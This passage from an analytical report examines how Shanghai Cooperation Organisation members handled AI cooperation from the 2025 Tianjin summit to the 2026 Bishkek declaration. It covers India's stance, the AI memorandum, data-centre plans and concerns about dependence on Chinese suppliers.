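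The argument that the offer builds dependence starts with switching suppliers, which can be expensive for a tax office or hospital once it has built its work around one company's models, hardware and technical standards. The supplier then gains influence over prices and updates. Some of the best evidence for this concern comes from Chinese institutions describing business opportunities. Shanghai International Studies University's *乌兹别克斯坦人工智能行业发展研究报告* (2026), a study of Uzbekistan's AI industry for companies going abroad, calls the country an important entry point for AI cooperation in Central Asia and a test market for firms' ability to deliver and adapt their products overseas. It advises Chinese companies to find local partners and begin with small demonstration projects, in a market where the rules, data and computing systems are still taking shape.

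The study does not advocate dependence, and it recommends complying with local data rules. But early suppliers to an unformed market often shape its standards, and WAICO is meant to harmonise standards too. A sister project, the China-BRICS AI centre, also supports companies' expansion abroad. Its enterprise committee began work in July 2025, and the first product released at the committee's launch was a framework to guide "the global expansion of AI enterprises", in the words of an official of a Chinese research academy quoted in China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025).

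Both arguments can be true of the same project. Training and open models help a country manage by itself, while a contract for a complete system that only the seller can maintain makes it more dependent on the seller. The May 2025 plan for the SCO centre includes training, open-source services and industrial cooperation, and China has not said how it will divide the effort among them.

Much also depends on whether a government has other suppliers. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that he wanted a new city, Alatau, to attract technology companies and investors "first of all, from China", according to his office's website, Akorda. His government had signed up to the American supply-chain group only weeks earlier. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have smaller economies and probably less room to bargain.

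## How members and outside observers responded

Governments and analysts said little about AI in their comments on the Tianjin summit, and far more about terrorism, American tariffs and relations between India and China. But the members returned to AI three times in the following year, and their decisions then are a better guide to their views than the speeches of 2025.

### Members' statements in 2025

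Modi presented India's policy on the SCO under three headings: security, connectivity and opportunity. According to the official account of his address, PMIndia's *PM participates in the 25th SCO Summit in Tianjin, China* (2025), security came first and mainly meant action against terrorism and the states that support it. Under connectivity, he backed the Iranian port of Chabahar and the International North-South Transport Corridor. Under opportunity, he spoke of start-ups, innovation, young people and shared heritage. The account does not mention AI, although it would fit easily under opportunity.

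AI was more prominent in the Indian press. The Tribune carried a report by the news agency ANI on India's AI commitments, but the report took Modi's views on AI from remarks he had made elsewhere. He had called for global governance and standards at the AI Action Summit in Paris earlier in 2025, and had spoken about risks, ethics and bias at the BRICS summit in Brazil. Just before travelling to China, he had also been in Tokyo, where India and Japan launched a joint AI initiative on language models, data centres and governance. India was preparing to host its own AI summit in February 2026. These other opportunities to pursue AI may explain why the subject had a low profile in India's SCO diplomacy.

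The Declaration mentions Kazakhstan's Alem.AI centre and the proposed centre in Dushanbe, presumably because the Kazakh and Tajik governments wanted to promote them. Tajikistan's president, Emomali Rahmon, praised the Global Governance Initiative as a sign of Xi's "vision and sense of responsibility", according to a Chinese readout that CSIS quotes. CSIS found praise for the initiative in the readouts of all nine meetings that Xi held with other leaders after announcing it. China wrote those readouts, so they are better evidence of what it wanted to publicise than of what its guests thought. AI is not among the initiative's five principles, so praising the initiative does not imply support for China's views on AI.

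The most enthusiastic comment on AI came from the SCO's deputy secretary-general, Oleg Kopylov, who spoke of a series of important agreements. China Daily (2025) described AI as one of the organisation's fastest-growing areas of cooperation. The number of AI documents had grown since 2022, but documents are easier to produce than joint projects, and Kopylov's job includes promoting the organisation.

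### How outsiders read the summit

CSIS did not mention AI in its analysis. It concentrated on Chinese influence, arguing that Xi used the summit to show that he could gather many different countries behind his criticism of the existing order. Its best evidence is that Xi launched the GGI at an organisation CSIS regards as effectively led by China, whereas he had launched an earlier global initiative, on development, at the UN General Assembly in 2021. CSIS concluded that the GGI was meant mainly to strengthen such bodies at the UN's expense, although Xi had insisted on protecting the UN's authority. It also found his language abstract and noted that he gave no plans for carrying out the initiative.

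The Polish institute PISM thought the group had become more united, largely because of US policy. The United States had imposed tariffs of 50% on India in August 2025 and cut foreign aid drastically, which in PISM's view made the SCO's complaints about the West more convincing to developing countries. PISM expected the members to press harder for reform of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. Its analysis mentions AI in one clause, which says the summit "endorsed" Chinese proposals that included closer cooperation on AI. "Endorsed" is too strong if it refers to the proposed AI mechanism, which the ten members only noted.

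The experts Li (2025) interviewed in *SCO summit*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, were more doubtful about unity. The report does not mention AI. Claus Soong of MERICS, a German research institute on China, said the summit looked good for Beijing but that "how well it is received is another question". He thought at least some countries were trying to avoid full alignment with China. Li noted that the leaders of Turkey, Egypt and India would not attend China's military parade two days after the summit. Sana Hashmi, a scholar at the Research Institute for Indo-Pacific Affairs, described India's approach as a balancing act based on self-interest. She thought it was too early to tell whether China would act on its pledges.

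Only one of these outside readings, Digital Watch's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high* (2025), was mainly about technology. It shares its headline with CADE's report and makes the same mistake about the Dushanbe centre and the AI mechanism, so the two are hardly independent. Digital Watch did ask how the GGI would affect the UN's own work on AI and digital policy, a useful question that the general analyses had missed.

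Ukraine's government, which is outside the SCO, criticised the Declaration for not mentioning the war in Ukraine, PISM reported. The United States was already cool towards the organisation before the summit. In September 2023 it and Israel cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on cooperation between the UN and the SCO, which passed by 80 votes to 2 with 47 abstentions, according to *SCO Summit Outcomes Vs Expectations* (Chopra, 2026), a commentary by a retired Indian air marshal. The UN secretary-general attended the Tianjin summit, but his attendance, the 2023 vote and Ukraine's criticism did not concern AI.

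Sceptics argue that the SCO produces broad statements, that its members disagree too much to act on them, and that China sets the agenda. In the SCO's favour, Chopra writes that many developing countries value it because it gives them a greater say in world affairs than Western-led institutions do. On AI, this would mean that a country such as Tajikistan, which has little influence over the companies and governments that shape the technology, could gain some by speaking as one of ten members. If the sceptics are right, the follow-up should be vague, with Chinese projects at the centre and India on the outside. On the more favourable view, the smaller members should be using the SCO to influence the rules for AI.

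### The Moscow communiqué

The members' heads of government met in Moscow on 17 and 18 November 2025. In the SCO's Russian text of their joint communiqué, the heads of delegation stressed that it was important to carry out the Chengdu Roadmap effectively. They also wanted cooperation to continue "on the basis of" the AI Statement, which India had not joined eleven weeks earlier.

India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, led its delegation in Moscow, and the sentence makes no exception for his country. The drafters could easily have made one, as they did in the communiqué's sentence backing the Belt and Road Initiative, which lists eight supporters and leaves India out. India did not join the AI Statement by accepting this wording, and it may have read the sentence as describing what the other nine would do. Still, a government that strongly objected to the Statement would probably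 have asked for different wording.

The communiqué was weaker on new projects. The heads of delegation only noted proposals for a meeting of AI experts in 2026, a high-level conference in Kazakhstan in 2027 on AI in the service of the SCO's economies, and a programme on future technologies. They also noted the adoption of the UN resolution that mentions the Dushanbe centre, whereas the leaders in Tianjin had welcomed it. The change of verb may only reflect different drafters, but it did not bring the centre closer to being set up.

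The text on the digital economy is firmer than the text on AI. The relevant ministries "will ensure" that a leaders' statement and an action plan on digital transformation are put into effect, but no ministry received a comparable instruction on AI.

### Data centres and computing power

On 27 April 2026 the members' ministers for information technology met in Bishkek and approved a concept covering regional data-processing centres, computing capacity and the development of an AI industry. SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum open* (2026) reports that the parties considered such modern infrastructure critical to "technological sovereignty" and to keeping digital services running. Technological sovereignty usually means that a country can operate important technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Shared regional centres could reduce dependence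 on suppliers outside the group, but a small member would still depend on the neighbour that hosted them.

The ministers also visited a forum called "Artificial Intelligence in the SCO Space: Trust and Sustainable Development". According to Kabar's *SCO forum on AI being held in Bishkek* (2026), officials, entrepreneurs and international organisations came to compare their uses of AI and discuss possible joint projects. Kyrgyzstan's digital minister told them that his country was open to international cooperation. Neither account reports a decision. The forum may have been the expert meeting on AI that the heads of delegation had noted in Moscow, although nobody in either account connects the two.

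The concept went further than the forum. BelTA reported that the members had agreed on it by the end of the Bishkek summit on 1 September 2026, and CADE counts it among the summit's 28 documents. It addresses smaller members' lack of computing power, but it is still at an early stage of planning. The published accounts give no location, capacity, budget or chip supplier, so it is impossible to say how much any member will gain.

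### The AI paragraph in the Bishkek Declaration

All ten members' leaders attended the Bishkek summit, according to Fergana's *SCO Leaders Sign 28 Agreements at Bishkek Anniversary Summit* (2026). Their Declaration has only one passage on AI. In the SCO's Chinese text, the members say the technology must be used safely and responsibly. They rule out misusing it to deliberately endanger human life and health, or to damage the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of states. They also stress the importance of signing a memorandum of understanding on AI.

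In the 2025 Tianjin declaration, the main AI paragraphs stood beside those on education, culture and health. In the 2026 Bishkek declaration, the AI passage comes after the paragraphs on information security and online terrorism and just before those on nuclear weapons. The members did not repeat their claim that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, nor did they mention the Chengdu Roadmap, the UN resolutions on AI or the centre in Dushanbe. They withdrew nothing they had said before, and an anniversary declaration has little room for detail, but the concern they chose to keep on AI was security.

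It is also the first of the leaders' declarations to connect AI with sovereignty. The members said that people must not use AI to harm sovereignty, but they did not claim a sovereign right to govern AI, as they again did for the internet. The wording is broad enough that a government could invoke it against an AI-assisted attack on a power station, or against a foreign chatbot that contradicts its position on a disputed border. But the word "deliberately" excludes accidents and side effects, which make up many of the harms that worry AI researchers. The list of qualities from Tianjin, such as reliability and fairness, had covered these better.

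On global governance in general, the leaders called for every country to take part, decide and benefit as an equal. This is close to the first principle of the GGI, but the Declaration does not mention the GGI, WAICO or China's AI application cooperation centre. If China was setting the agenda, it did not have enough influence to get its main projects into the text that all ten members signed, despite the praise the GGI had received in Tianjin.

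### The AI memorandum and India

The ten governments' memorandum on AI is the best evidence of whether India changed its position. CADE reports that the "member states" signed it, and the Declaration describes it as a memorandum of the SCO member states. Neither description is enough to show that India signed, because the 2025 AI Statement was also issued in the name of the whole Council but left India out.

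India very probably signed the memorandum, although it is unclear which officials signed for each government. The better evidence is a list of 13 summit outcomes from India's Ministry of External Affairs, summarised by Chopra, which includes the memorandum. The ministry says the memorandum gives India scope to share its experience with AI and digital services, promote responsible and inclusive use, and build technology partnerships. The ministry would have little reason to say this if India had not joined.

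However, India had not reversed its position on the AI Statement. The memorandum is a new document and may well lack the features that kept India away in 2025, such as the welcome for a Chinese plan on AI capacity-building. Memoranda of understanding usually record a wish to cooperate and create few or no duties, so this one was probably easy to accept. Chopra's summary of the ministry's list does not include the concept for data centres, so India's position on that is less certain.

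India's wider policy had hardly changed, and it was again the only member missing from the sentence on the Belt and Road. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *SCO Summit Concludes with Declarations but No Economic Breakthrough* (2026) attributes this to the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a part of the Belt and Road that crosses territory India claims in Kashmir. India has no territorial reason to avoid a memorandum on AI. The members are divided, as the sceptics said, but the division matters less for AI than for roads and railways.

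AI was still not a priority for Modi himself. PMIndia's official account (2026) shows that he repeated his three headings and mentioned technology, innovation and start-ups, but not AI. He wanted the group to turn the headings into "concrete outcomes", according to IANS's *Several India-led and backed initiatives find place in Bishkek Declaration* (2026). The Indian priorities that IANS identified in the Declaration were official status for English and three forums, for young scientists, young authors and dialogue among civilisations.

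### From "noted" to adopted

Most of the AI proposals that the members had noted in 2025 were no further forward in the Bishkek Declaration.

| Proposal | Tianjin, September 2025 | Moscow, November 2025 | Bishkek Declaration, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO mechanism for AI cooperation | Noted | Not in the AI paragraphs | Not mentioned; memorandum on AI instead |
| Programme on future technologies | Noted | Noted | Not mentioned |
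| SCO body for frontier technologies | Noted, as a "mechanism" | Noted, as a "committee" | Not mentioned |
| AI conference in Kazakhstan in 2027 | Not in the AI paragraphs | Noted | Not mentioned |

The memorandum is the closest that any proposal noted in Tianjin has come to being adopted. It may set up the mechanism proposed there or replace it. The data-centre concept became an agreed document, but it came through the information technology ministers and was not among the proposals the leaders noted in Tianjin.

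SCO's *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026) puts the total for the whole summit at 28 documents. In *Bishkek's real test*, a commentary in an Indian newspaper, Singh (2026) wrote that "the volume alone proves nothing", though he saw ambition in it. Ukraine's intelligence service, whose government is at war with an SCO member, went further and called the SCO a platform for ad hoc coordination. The agency's main evidence was the lack of agreement on the Development Bank, rather than anything related to AI.

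Members also added new proposals. Mirziyoyev (2026), in *Address by the President of the Republic of Uzbekistan Shavkat Mirziyoyev*, asked for a decision to create an open multilingual data corpus, a shared collection of material in the members' languages. China had proposed similar text collections at its AI forum in May 2025. Mirziyoyev also offered to host an SCO forum on AI in Tashkent in 2027. He welcomed WAICO as Xi's initiative and wanted the SCO to be among its first partners, so a smaller member was actively supporting China's agenda on this point.

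Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed a network of AI centres that would link universities, research institutes and technology companies, as Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Tokayev proposes SCO network of AI centers with universities, tech firms* (2026) reported. CADE's summary of the summit adds a Tajik proposal for a regional digital platform on farming and ecology, and a Chinese offer of 100 technology cooperation projects over three years, the only offer in the summary that included a number. The other governments may depend on Chinese money and equipment to carry out their own proposals.

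These are mostly plans for building and using AI, and they do little to support the hope that the SCO would give smaller countries a voice in writing the rules for it. Pakistan came closest, proposing a framework on "sovereign AI infrastructure and governance" to promote responsible and inclusive development. Pakistan holds the chair until the 2027 summit and has named AI among its priorities, so it can keep the proposal on the agenda, but the SCO can adopt it only if India does not object.
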